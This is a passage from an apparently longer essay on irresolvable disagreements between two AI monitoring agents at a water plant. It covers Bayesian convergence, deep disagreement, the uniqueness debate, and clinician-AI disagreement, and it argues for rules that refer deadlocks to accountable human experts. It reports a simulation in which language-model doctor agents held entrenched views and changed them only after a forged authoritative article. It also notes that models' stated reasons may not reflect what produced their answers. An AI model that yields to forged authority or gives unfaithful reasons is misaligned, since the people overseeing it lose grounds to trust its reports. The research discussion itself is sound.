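| Evidence | A, starting at 50% | B, starting at 10% | B, if certain that A's instrument always reads positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two original readings | 69% | 20% | 3% |
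| One more positive reading | 95% | 69% | 3% |
| Two more positive readings | 99.5% | 95% | 3% |
| One negative reading instead | 20% | 3% | impossible in B's view |

With an action threshold of 50%, A now wants to close the tank, and the version of B that trusts A's test wants to leave it open. After one more reading, both will close the tank if the result is positive and leave it open if it is negative, so the disagreement is resolvable if the result arrives in time. If the test takes an hour and the valve decision is due in 30 minutes, the agents cannot settle it, even though their reasoning and the water are the same.

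The two agents will never have exactly the same credence. Each shared reading multiplies both agents' odds by the same ratio, so A's odds are always nine times B's. The gap between their probabilities shrinks only because both approach 0% or 100%. If resolution required identical credences, this disagreement would be irresolvable, so it is more useful to ask whether both credences end up on the same side of the threshold.

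More evidence can also start a conflict. At a threshold of 75%, A (at 69%) and B (at 20%) both favour leaving the tank open. One positive reading moves A to 95% and B to 69%, so only A is above the threshold and they disagree about what to do. A second positive reading moves B above it too, and they agree again.

The B in the last column treats A's test as one that always reads positive. Such a test has a likelihood ratio of 1, so B ignores A's readings and combines its prior of 10% with its own negative reading to get 3%. Each new positive reading from A therefore widens the gap between the agents. They need a different kind of evidence, such as the result of A's test on sterile water. If the plant has no sterile water and no third instrument, they may be unable to get such evidence before the deadline.

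### Why shared data usually makes opinions merge

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about agents that start with different priors and watch the same sequence of events. The agents' opinions about the future will converge if they agree on what events are possible (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*).

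QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, separates two forms of the condition. Suppose that whatever the first agent considers impossible, the second does too. Then the second agent can be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event will shrink to zero. If the condition also holds the other way round, both agents can be certain of it. ("Impossible" here means having a probability of zero.)

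The agents with priors of 50% and 10% accept the same error rates, so they agree on which outcomes are possible and can both expect their beliefs to merge. If B is certain that A's instrument is faulty, B does not meet the condition, because it assigns zero probability to a negative reading. B could not use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs after such a reading.

This would change if B saw even a small chance, say 1%, that A's instrument works as A claims. Ten positive readings would leave B's probability of contamination close to 3%, because B expects a stuck instrument to produce them. But nine positives and one negative would prove that the instrument is not stuck. If its errors are independent, this result is about 43 million times as likely from a contaminated tank as from a clean one, so B would become almost certain of contamination. The negative reading is evidence against contamination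 when taken alone, but here it would raise B's estimate by giving B reason to take the other nine seriously.

This case also illustrates the one-way condition. A is certain that a negative reading will eventually appear and lead B to agree with A, while B thinks there is a 99% chance that none ever will. An engineer can avoid the worst of the problem by never setting an agent's credence in a possible fault to exactly 0% or 100%.

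### When shared data leaves agents apart

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem concerns forecasts of future data, and agents can agree on those forecasts while disagreeing about the state of the world that produces the data. Suppose a new sensor has read positive 70% of the time over many thousands of readings. A and B both put the chance of a positive next reading at 70%. A considers this rate four times as likely if the tank is contaminated. B considers it four times as likely if the tank is clean, because it suspects that the sensor reacts to a harmless mineral. If their priors for contamination are 50% and 10%, A ends up at 80% and B at 3%. More readings would only confirm the 70% rate, which neither disputes.

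*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that a tiny amount of uncertainty about the meaning of the data can be enough to prevent agreement. In the usual model, each agent is sure how often a signal occurs in each state of the world, so both learn the true state from a long enough run of signals and agree. The paper instead lets each agent give some probability to every possible frequency, while concentrating nearly all of it around the original value. For every version of the usual model, there is a way to do this that leaves both agents almost certain that their beliefs will differ substantially in the long run, however small the added uncertainty.

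This is compatible with each agent being almost certain that it will learn the truth, because A can be confident that it will learn the truth without being confident that B will. Once the agents know the long-run frequency, each agent's beliefs depend on how probable it considered that frequency in one state compared with the other. Two agents can spread their probabilities over the possible frequencies in nearly the same way and still have very different ratios between the two states at the frequency they observe.

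Only some kinds of uncertainty prevent agreement. In one standard example, agents fail to agree if the probability they give to unexpected frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, but still agree if it falls off quickly, as in a normal distribution. Agents with very little uncertainty also nearly agree for a long time before their beliefs diverge, so two monitors that agree after a thousand readings might not agree after a million.

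Acemoglu and colleagues defend their assumption with the example of a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of a programme. Residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the measurements were wrong or that the instruments were responding to something in the geology. An agent that was certain what residue meant could never draw that conclusion. But agents that can question what the data means may question it to different degrees. If their disagreement stalls, A and B should therefore seek evidence about the sensor, for instance by testing it on water that comes from the same source and that they know is clean.

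### Disagreement without a common standard

The fourth criterion comes from the philosopher Robert Fogelin, whose 1985 paper *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* claims that argument cannot resolve some disputes. Fogelin observes that people in an argument normally share many beliefs and some procedures for settling disputes. When A and B argue about an overdue sensor, both accept that calibration matters and that the maintenance log records it. If a dispute is about these shared beliefs and procedures, the two sides have nothing left to appeal to. Argument in the normal sense then becomes impossible, and any change of mind will come from some other kind of persuasion.

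Two people in a deep disagreement, in this sense, may both be calm, consistent, well informed and free of prejudice. Fogelin's examples are abortion, where people can agree on the biology and still differ over the moral status of a fetus, and affirmative action, where they can differ over whether groups as well as individuals have moral claims. People may also fail to settle a shallow disagreement because one of them is stubborn.

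Agrippa's trilemma, an ancient puzzle, gives Fogelin's argument some support. Anyone who defends a standard must appeal to another standard, argue in a circle or stop at something they merely assume. If two people stop at different assumptions, neither can show that the other is wrong without begging the question.

Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people often create common ground while they argue. They can put the disputed point aside, look for claims that both accept and work back from there. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that suspending judgement can be a rational resolution. If neither side can show that its standard is better, both should give up their confidence, and then they no longer disagree. This works better for beliefs than for actions, because the tank's valve has to be open or shut even if the agents suspend judgement. Michael Lynch's reply appeals to practical reasons. He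 argues that people choosing methods of inquiry for a society, without knowing what position they would occupy in it, would have reason to favour methods that anybody can use and repeat.

Lugg's reply seems right for most disputes between machines that do the same job. Suppose A counts a rapid genetic test as evidence of contamination and B counts only live cultures. Their standards differ, but both accept cultures, so they can check how often the genetic test agrees with cultures. The dispute would be deeper if A held that cultures miss the most dangerous strains and that only the genetic test detects them, because the agents could then no longer use either test to check the other. Even then, both might accept records of who fell ill after drinking from similar tanks.

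Agents can't easily tell that they have reached a deep disagreement, because they would have to know that no common ground remained, and failing to find any is weak evidence of that. They can also be stuck without a deep disagreement. For example, two agents may share every relevant standard but need a test result that will arrive after their deadline.

### Whether one body of evidence permits two beliefs

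A related dispute is whether A's credence of 69% and B's credence of 20% can both be rational if their priors don't reflect any further evidence. Both agents have the same two readings and updated correctly.

According to the uniqueness thesis, two agents with the same evidence cannot both be justified in holding different attitudes to a claim, because a body of evidence justifies at most one. Roger White defended the thesis in 2005 with a thought experiment. Suppose your evidence permits you either to believe or to disbelieve a claim, and you have two pills, one that would make you believe it and one that would make you disbelieve it. Taking a pill at random would seem as good as thinking the matter through, since either way you would end up with a permitted attitude. White finds this absurd. An engineer who types 50% instead of 10% into a monitoring program's settings file makes a similar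 choice for the program, because the number can affect which belief it forms from the same evidence.

Those who reject uniqueness are called permissivists. Many Bayesians are permissivists by default, since they allow an agent a wide choice of priors. Miriam Schoenfield answered White in 2014 by pointing out that people weigh evidence by their own standards, which they consider the most likely to lead to the truth. So they have no reason to be indifferent between following those standards and taking a pill, even if they admit that other standards are also reasonable.

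Thomas Kelly offers a different defence, drawn from William James. An inquirer has two goals, believing truths and avoiding errors, and people may reasonably weigh them differently. A cautious person may suspend judgement on evidence that convinces a bolder one. This is plausible for belief and disbelief, but it gives A and B no reason for different credences, because the action threshold already accounts for how bad their errors would be.

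If uniqueness is true, at least one of the two credences is unjustified, so there is a mistake to find. But the agents may be unable to find it by the deadline, and each may think the other made it. If permissivism is true, there may be no mistake. The disagreement could count as irresolvable in either case, so irresolvability can be defined without settling which view is true. That question would matter more to an engineer deciding whether a lasting disagreement is a sign of a fault.

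### Entrenched beliefs in a medical simulation

Some agents appear stuck in their views without meeting any of the four criteria. In *Ask WhAI*, Moore, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models play doctors from different specialties, using instructions such as "you are a pediatric neurologist". The doctors examined an invented case of a child who suddenly develops severe obsessive-compulsive symptoms after an infection. Real specialists have disagreed for decades about whether infections can cause such symptoms. The agents shared a medical record, and after each appointment the researchers privately asked each one what it believed.

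The agents started from different positions, roughly those of their professions. The neurologist was sceptical of an infectious cause. It thought infections were too common to be evidence of one, and wanted either a specific antibody or a well-controlled trial. The rheumatologist found an infectious cause plausible because it knew of similar illnesses that follow infections. The psychiatrist treated the case as obsessive-compulsive disorder of unknown cause, and the general pediatrician tended to defer to specialists.

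Moore and colleagues then tried to change these views by giving all the agents a bulletin that the American Academy of Pediatrics had recognized the syndrome as a focus for research. The pediatrician moved from sceptical to neutral by the third appointment and to belief by the fifteenth. Without the bulletin, it had only reached neutral by the fifteenth. Every other agent also changed its stance except the neurologist, which kept citing a 2008 study as a refutation, although Moore and colleagues say the study does not support that claim. All the agents also assumed that the child had to have a current streptococcal infection, even though other illnesses that follow infections don't require one. Most attempts to shift these assumptions had little effect. The agents moved only when the researchers inserted a made-up article in which the Academy said that infections can trigger the symptoms.

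The evidence is against calling the neurologist's disagreement with the rheumatologist irresolvable. The researchers kept finding new steps to try, and the neurologist also responded to evidence. In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues varied the order in which the specialists saw the child and scored each agent's belief in an infectious cause from 0 to 10. The neurologist's scores were the lowest after its first appointment, but all the specialists had higher scores by the last one, as information accumulated in the record.

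The fourth criterion comes closest to being met, because the neurologist and the rheumatologist seem to require different kinds of proof. But the neurologist accepted Sydenham chorea, a movement disorder that follows streptococcal infection, as a genuine illness largely because of historical precedent. A colleague could ask why the present case needs a higher standard of proof.

Some of the stubbornness also depended on how the researchers asked the question. A pediatrician agent that had to say whether it was sceptical, neutral or convinced remained sceptical through the first ten appointments. When Moore and colleagues asked it for a list of likely diagnoses, it chose a syndrome of the disputed kind by the second appointment. The underlying model could apparently recognize the diagnosis while playing a doctor who doubted it. The experiment involved one invented case, with three runs for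 each order of specialists, and the models are no longer current, but an operator should still try rewording the question before concluding that an agent cannot change its position.

The made-up article raises a problem for the second criterion. It changed the agents' minds by invoking an institution's authority, without supplying a genuine finding. If any message that produces agreement counts as a resolution, almost no dispute between suggestible agents is irresolvable, because someone could always end it with a convincing forgery.

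### A working definition

A disagreement is irresolvable if no series of permitted steps that the agents can complete by the deadline could give them genuine evidence or sound reasons that would lead them to the same choice. Whether it is irresolvable therefore depends on the particular agents, the steps they are permitted to take, and the deadline.

An irresolvable disagreement can become resolvable if the agents, the steps they are allowed to take, the evidence they can obtain or the time they have changes. The dispute may end if an engineer repairs B's fixed belief about A's instrument, or if the operator allows the agents to take water from the inlet. A delivery of sterile water would let them obtain new evidence, and a later deadline would give them time to use it. A disagreement is therefore irresolvable only while these conditions stay the same.

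The definition concerns whether agents reach the same choice, not the same credence. A at 95% and B at 69% still disagree in belief, but if this leads them to disagree about a later decision, they can treat that decision as a new dispute with its own threshold and deadline. The definition also requires genuine evidence or sound reasons, so it excludes agreements that agents reach through forgery or a bargain, or because one of them gives up.

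A disagreement is "not yet resolved" if the agents still disagree but could take a step that might settle it. Ancient doctors and philosophers debated a similar distinction. The Empiricists, a school of medicine, took endless disagreement about the hidden causes of disease as a sign that nobody could know them. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus said only that such disputes had remained undecided so far, and he kept inquiring. A and B should be just as cautious after many failed attempts, because a step they haven't tried might still settle the disagreement.

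The word "could" also means that a disagreement is resolvable if at least one possible test result would end it. Suppose the only test available in time is a weak one that reads positive on 75% of contaminated tanks and 25% of clean ones. A positive result would move A from 69% to 87% and B from 20% to 43%, leaving them on opposite sides of a 50% threshold. A negative result would move them to 43% and 8%, and both would leave the tank open. The disagreement is therefore resolvable, but A puts the chance of a negative result at 40% and B puts it at 65%, so the agents still have to decide whether the test is worth the delay.

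### Stopping too early or too late

Agents that give up too early waste people's time on questions that one more reading would have answered, and may leave people to decide without that reading. If they give up too late, the valve stays where it is while they talk. Stein and colleagues point out that in a health crisis or natural disaster, making a decision can be better than continuing to disagree, even if the decision relies partly on inaccurate information.

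A simple calculation shows when another step is worth trying. Let *h* be the harm from each hour of delay, *t* the number of hours the step takes, *q* the chance that it settles the dispute, and *R* the full cost of referring the decision to people, including the harm done while they decide. Referring the decision immediately costs *R*. Trying the step first costs *ht*, and if it fails the agents must refer the decision anyway, for an average total of *ht* + (1 − *q*)*R*. The step is worth trying if

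*q* > *ht* / *R*

Suppose referring the decision is as bad as three hours of delay. A one-hour test is then worth running if it has more than a one-in-three chance of settling the matter. The weak test meets this condition on both agents' estimates, 40% and 65%. If it took two hours, it would need a chance above two in three, so both agents should refer the decision instead. A's own test is certain to settle the dispute at a threshold of 50%, so it would be worth running if it took less than three hours and the result came before the deadline.

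The formula assumes that people would decide no better than the agents would after settling the dispute. If people would decide better because they know something the agents do not, the case for early referral is stronger. The agents may also disagree about *h*. While the valve is open, A expects more than three times as much harm from delay as B does, because it thinks contamination is more than three times as likely. Closing the valve in the meantime would not be neutral, because A favored closing it from the start.

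The agents' disagreement about the water can therefore lead them to disagree about when to stop arguing. An operator can prevent this by setting the deadline before any disagreement arises and basing it on something neither agent disputes. For example, if water takes two hours to travel from the tank to the first house, the deadline has to leave people enough of that time to decide and close the valve.

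## Why the decision may fall to the responsible human experts

When the deadline arrives and A and B still want the valve in different positions, somebody or something else has to choose. The argument for leaving the choice to the responsible people, here the plant's duty engineer and its water-quality officer, has four premises:

1. The agents cannot settle the question with the steps and time available.
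2. Something must still be done, because leaving the valve where it is also has consequences.
3. A tie-break rule, such as "close the tank whenever the agents are stuck", decides without new evidence about this tank, and somebody chose the rule.
4. The responsible people can answer for the outcome, set the cost of each error, order new tests and draw on evidence that the agents lack.

The case for giving the decision to human experts depends on the shortcomings of tie-break rules and on what the experts can add. The need to act is not enough of a reason, because a coin toss would also end the deadlock.

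### What a tie-break rule can do

Agents A and B started from different priors and reached 69% and 20% on the same two readings. Suppose a false alarm and a miss each count as a loss of one unit. Tossing a coin then has an expected loss of 0.5, whatever the state of the water. Closing the tank has an expected loss of 0.31 on A's credence and 0.80 on B's, while leaving it open has an expected loss of 0.69 on A's and 0.20 on B's. Any rule that A considers better than a coin is therefore one that B considers worse, so whoever writes the rule has to favor one agent's credence over the other's.

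There may be good grounds for a rule that closes the tank whenever the agents cannot resolve their disagreement. If a laboratory found contamination in 30 of the last 40 tanks over which the agents got stuck, closing the tank is a sensible default. Somebody still has to judge that those tanks resemble this one, but they can do so calmly when writing the rule, with colleagues to consult, which may be better than judging under pressure at three in the morning. So some of what people contribute is a reason for them to decide when the agents get stuck, but some is only a reason for them to approve a rule beforehand.

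| What people contribute | Could they contribute it through a rule approved beforehand? |
|---|---|
| Answering for the outcome | Yes, if they could foresee the kinds of mistake the rule might make |
| Setting the cost of each error | Mostly, but not if the costs change from day to day |
| Ordering new tests | Only the tests they thought of in advance |
| Evidence the agents lack | No, if it concerns this tank today |

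The harm that each kind of error would do determines the action threshold, which an operator can usually set in advance. An exception would be a day when the local hospital's reserve supply has failed, so closing a clean tank would do far more harm than usual.

New evidence is a better reason to decide now. Suppose the duty engineer has taken calls from local clinics about stomach illness, and such calls are eight times as likely if the tank is contaminated. The calls would raise A's probability of contamination from 69% to 95% and B's from 20% to 67%. With a threshold of 50%, both agents would then close the tank. The disagreement was irresolvable for the agents only because they did not receive these calls.

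An operator could respond by sending the clinics' reports to the agents in future. If people hold evidence that the agents lack, that is a reason for people to decide only when the agents cannot receive or interpret the evidence before the deadline.

### Who answers for the outcome

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) distinguishes three senses of "responsible". If a fly gets in a scientist's eye and she stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, she is causally responsible for the deaths that follow. If she drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning others can rightly blame or punish her. Role responsibility is the duties that come with a position, such as keeping the laboratory safe. A and B can be causally responsible for an outbreak, but punishing them makes no sense, because punishment cannot affect them as it affects a person.

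A responsibility gap exists when an autonomous system causes harm and nobody is morally responsible for the harm. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create such gaps, and Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Both hold that we can fairly blame people only for what they control, and that nobody controls the decisions of such a system once it is running.

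*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control at the moment it happened. For example, a driver who knows he has epilepsy is responsible if he has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist, because he knew the risk and chose to drive. On this view, people are responsible if they helped to cause the harm, were able to weigh up the options and decide, and knew or should have known what could go wrong. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can meet these conditions without being able to predict whom it will kill. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, there may still be nobody responsible for it.

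The chapter also gives reasons to doubt that a gap would matter much. Blame discourages people from repeating a wrong, but engineers may be able to prevent it from happening again by repairing the system. Blame also affirms the victim's worth, but a funeral can do this too. The second point is less convincing in the case of the plant, where people who fell ill might want someone to explain the decision as well as show them respect.

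*Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) uses "responsibility gap" for a different problem, in which a group is responsible but each member's share is unclear. Philosophers also call this the problem of many hands. A standard example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made matters worse. Unclear shares of responsibility seem the more likely problem for A and B. The engineer who set B's prior, the manager who approved the tie-break rule and the firm that made the sensor could each blame the others. The operator can reduce the problem by naming, in advance, the person who will answer for unresolved disputes.

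The accountable person does not have to decide each dispute. A manager who approves the rule "close the tank whenever the agents cannot resolve a disagreement" knows that it will sometimes cut off clean water, and can take responsibility for that. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool that lacks the capacity for ethical judgement. Even if this is right, the accountable person could be the one who approved the rule.

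Involving a person at the last moment does not guarantee that anyone can answer for the choice. If the duty engineer receives two percentages and has one minute to respond, he has little chance to weigh anything. It would be unfair to blame him more than the people who put him in that position.

### When a doctor and a diagnostic system disagree

The closest parallel to the plant's problem comes from medicine. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, ask what a doctor should do when an AI system contradicts their diagnosis. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need another test. The doctor cannot do this with a system that finds statistical patterns in data, because it does not respond to medical arguments. Tools that make its output easier to interpret still leave the doctor to supply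 the reasons. The doctor cannot dismiss an accurate system without justification, but also cannot explain why its answer should prevail.

Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They think the first doctor should not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

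Under Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement", the doctor makes a diagnosis first, and the system then makes its own. If the two match, the doctor can go ahead. If they conflict, the doctor must consult another doctor. Kempt and Nagel argue that exchanging reasons can resolve a disagreement, whereas siding with the more accurate party only decides it. Similarly, a tie-break rule would only decide the dispute over the tank, but the clinics' calls could resolve it because both agents would accept them as evidence.

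The parallel is imperfect because one party to the medical dispute is already a responsible person, while neither A nor B is. Kempt and Nagel also had in mind systems that return a diagnosis, whereas language models can state reasons and answer objections, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the speed of automated diagnosis. They say that where no doctors are available, the need for care can outweigh the concern about responsibility. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they also discuss the risk that doctors will look at the machine's answer first and fit their own diagnosis to it. They suggest a system that only reacts to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

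Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that consulting a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the system treats agreement as unproblematic. A doctor and a system can agree by coincidence, or for different reasons, and both be wrong. If the doctor needs a colleague because nobody can inspect the system's reasons, the doctor also needs one when the two agree. Every case would then need a second doctor, and the system would save no time.

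Agreement can be wrong, but that doesn't mean it needs as much checking as disagreement. Suppose both parties answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and err independently. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, each has only an even chance of being right, so another doctor's time is better spent on those cases. Agreement is less reliable when the parties share errors or when one has persuaded the other. A hospital or a water plant could guard against this by checking a random sample of agreements.

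### Why disagreement can be valuable

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) questions whether doctors should always try to overcome a disagreement with an AI system. It criticizes the general policies of deferring to the system, overruling it, and asking another doctor. In its example, an imaginary but well-tested system recommends a full dose of a blood thinner for a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The physician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient without treatment.

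Both recommendations are cautious, but the system's is meant to prevent harm from the clot, and Parker's is meant to prevent bleeding. The system relies on comparing the patient with many similar ones, while Parker relies on seeing that the patient is stable and hearing that the patient has had bad experiences with such drugs. The disagreement might lead Parker to prescribe a short course of the drug, which neither had proposed. Consulting another doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might make yet another recommendation.

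The responsible people at the plant may also find an option that the agents did not have. Suppose they can leave the valve open and tell residents to boil their water. The loss is 0.1 units if the tank is clean, because boiling water is inconvenient, and 0.3 if it is contaminated, because some residents will not get the warning. The table compares the expected losses, with a false alarm and a miss still counted as one unit each.

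| Option | On A's credence (69%) | On B's credence (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Close the tank | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Leave it open | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Leave it open and issue a boil-water notice | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Both agents should now prefer the notice, although they still disagree about the water. If they had averaged their credences or followed the agent with the better record, nobody would have had a reason to look for this option. But once people have thought of it, they can add it to the agents' permitted choices.

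Pozzi and colleagues conclude that medicine should not have one standard protocol for all such disagreements. This is good advice for how an expert should think through a case, but an operator still needs a standing rule for who decides. Without one, people will spend the available time arguing about procedure.

The duty engineer and the water-quality officer might also reach opposite conclusions. Hospitals handle such disagreements by putting one physician in charge of hearing the other opinions and deciding on a diagnosis. The plant can likewise give one person the final say. This ends the dispute and makes someone accountable for the decision, though it does not make that person's judgement more accurate than a colleague's. Disagreement between experts also suggests that the question is close, which is a reason to prefer a choice they can reverse, such as the boil-water notice.

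Expertise in water quality is not enough to decide how to weigh illness against the loss of supply. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether doctors should tell patients about a disagreement with an AI system, and how much the patient's preferences should count. The people who drink from the tank have a similar claim to be heard. The operator has to consult them before a dispute arises, because there will be no time to do so during one.

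### Whether people would judge better

People may be less accurate than the agents whose dispute they have to decide. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, an average combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores.

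Combining people with AI gave better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. In MIT Sloan's (2024) summary of the results, combinations showed promise on creative work but often fell short on decisions, which include operating a valve.

Those experiments tested older AI systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the comparison using AI agents that find new studies and extract their results with minimal human involvement. Among experiments that also tested AI alone, it estimates the gap at −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18), compared with an earlier interval of −0.39 to −0.07. The intervals overlap, so combinations have not necessarily become worse, but there is no sign that the problem has gone away.

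These averages cover many kinds of task, but the responsible people would see only the disputes that the agents could not settle. The operator therefore cannot use the averages directly to choose who should decide a deadlock. The relevant comparison is between the people's record on such disputes and the record of the rule that would otherwise decide them.

Suppose the rule is right in 69% of deadlocks, and an expert looks only at the same evidence and errs independently of the rule. If the expert is right in 75% of deadlocks, then when the two conflict, the expert is right 57% of the time and should prevail. If the expert is right in only 65% of deadlocks, the 57% falls to 45%, and the operator should follow the rule. An excellent record on ordinary tanks is not enough to justify following the expert, because the tanks the agents disagree about may also be the hardest for people.

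### Whether people can follow the dispute

An expert who cannot assess the arguments may side with whichever machine sounds more confident. Clinicians disagree about how much weight to give a machine's opinion. In the interviews reported in *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some compared an AI second opinion on a possible skin cancer to one from a greater expert, and others to one from a peer or a less expert colleague.

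*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested how people with strong prior beliefs respond to arguments from AI. Half of the 68 US participants held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half held sceptical ones. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. The researchers used scientific papers to determine the correct answers.

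Each participant first gave an answer and a confidence level. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question either. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. The researchers collected 448 sessions of each kind.

| Participants | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before single adviser | Right after single adviser |
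|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Participants were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Among sceptical participants, the advantage was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

The single adviser was persuasive even when it was wrong. When it argued against a participant who had started with the right answer, the participant kept that answer only 49% of the time. The reported figures imply that debate helped mainstream participants correct hardly more of their wrong answers than one adviser did (about 43% compared with 42%). But debate protected their right answers better, as they abandoned only 13% of them after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing one adviser.

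Debate also made participants' confidence more accurate. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Always stating 50% would have scored 0.25. Participants were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

The experiment suggests that the responsible people should hear both A and B, even if one sounds much surer. It does not show that hearing both is enough, because the claims were in ordinary language and the debaters cited sources. When the questions were much harder, the weak AI judges in Jiang and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance at choosing between two answers after a debate. Real experts should know more than Rahman's participants, who were not specialists, but they might still be unable to judge a dispute about the internal workings of two sensors.

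Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as a judge. When they gave it a persona with the background and beliefs of a human participant, and told the debaters about this persona, it was right 78.5% of the time after a debate. Without a persona, it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as people. An operator who cared only about accuracy might therefore refer a deadlock to an AI judge. At the plant, such a judge would be one more consultant, and the agents should ask it before treating their dispute as irresolvable. Like any consultant, it could share one agent's errors, especially if it ran on the same model, as the judge and the debaters did in this part of the experiment.

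### When a human decision is the worse choice

A rule can act immediately, while people take time. Let *w* be the share of deadlocks that the rule gets wrong, *v* the share that people get wrong, *K* the average cost of a wrong choice, *h* the harm from each hour of delay, and *t* the hours that people need. A human decision is better if

(*w* − *v*)*K* > *ht*

Suppose the rule chooses wrongly in 31% of deadlocks and the experts in 20%, and a wrong choice is as bad as a ten-hour delay. Leaving the decision to the experts then avoids, on average, as much harm as a delay of 1.1 hours (11% of ten hours). The operator should therefore wait for them if they need one hour, but not if they need two.

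If people are no more accurate than the rule, the left-hand side is zero or negative, and any delay makes matters worse. People are likely to be no more accurate when they have no new evidence, cannot order a test in time, and see only the options that the agents had. The same is likely when they cannot follow the dispute and rely on how confident each agent sounds. Very short deadlines can rule out a human decision even if people would judge better, as when pilots have less than a minute to avoid a collision. In all these cases, the responsible people should approve a rule beforehand and be accountable for its results.

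The operator can find out which case applies by recording what people decided in each deadlock, what the rule would have done, and what the laboratory later found. Forty deadlocks would be too few to reliably tell an expert who is right 80% of the time from a rule that is right 69% of the time. Until more have been recorded, the operator has to judge by how good people's evidence is and whether they could have given it to the agents.

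## How an unresolved disagreement is referred to people

An operator who wants people to settle a deadlock must tell the agents when to ask, whom to ask, what to send, and what to do with the valve until somebody answers. Several groups proposed such rules in 2026 for systems built on language models. They have mostly tested whether the software works, and have hardly tested whether people then make better decisions. Breast screening offers better evidence about the results of referral, because clinics routinely send disagreements between two readers of a mammogram to arbitration.

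### When to ask

The simplest rule is for an agent to ask a person when it is unsure. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as one of three triggers in a protocol for contact between agents and people. An agent asks a person if its confidence in its next action falls below a set level, if the action is irreversible, or if it is stuck in a loop or has used up its permitted reasoning steps.

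In their demonstration, an agent asks a person when its confidence is below 80%. This rule would miss the original dispute at the tank, where A is 90% confident that the water is contaminated and B is 80% confident that it is clean, so neither would ask. The agents need a separate rule for disagreement, and it should have them refer a dispute to people once it counts as irresolvable.

Manivannan (2026), in *BoardroomAI*, has a longer list. In this system, specialist agents advise a manager, and a moderator program asks for human judgement in six situations:

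- Two firm requirements conflict.
- The choice depends on a trade-off between values.
- The options are nearly tied, and the result is sensitive to the assumptions.
- Sources contradict each other and the agents cannot resolve the conflict.
- A person's instruction is ambiguous.
- The system's record of which conclusions depend on which premises is unreliable.

The contradictory tank readings would fall under the fourth condition, and a dispute over how much worse a miss is than a false alarm would fall under the second. The moderator is not allowed to settle a conflict of values by averaging the agents' confidence. These conditions are only a proposal so far. Manivannan's experiments test how the system revises a plan after a person changes something, and Manivannan leaves the rules for asking people to later work.

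### Accepting, seeking context or referring

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, sort cases by whether the agents reach the same decision and whether they give similar reasons. Each of the four combinations has a default rule. The table also shows how many of 600 test items fell into each group and how much people disagreed about them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

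| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Default rule | Items | Disagreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Accept the decision | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Same | Accept it and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Different | Different | Seek context, or discuss again | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | Refer the case to a person | 76 | 0.782 |

When agents disagree and give different reasons, they may be interpreting the case differently, so more information could help. If they describe the case in much the same way and still disagree, they probably weigh the same considerations differently, and more discussion may only hide that difference. These rules are defaults, and the system should refer any case to a person if the risk is high or the law requires it. In a low-risk case, it can accept a decision without referral if referral would be expensive.

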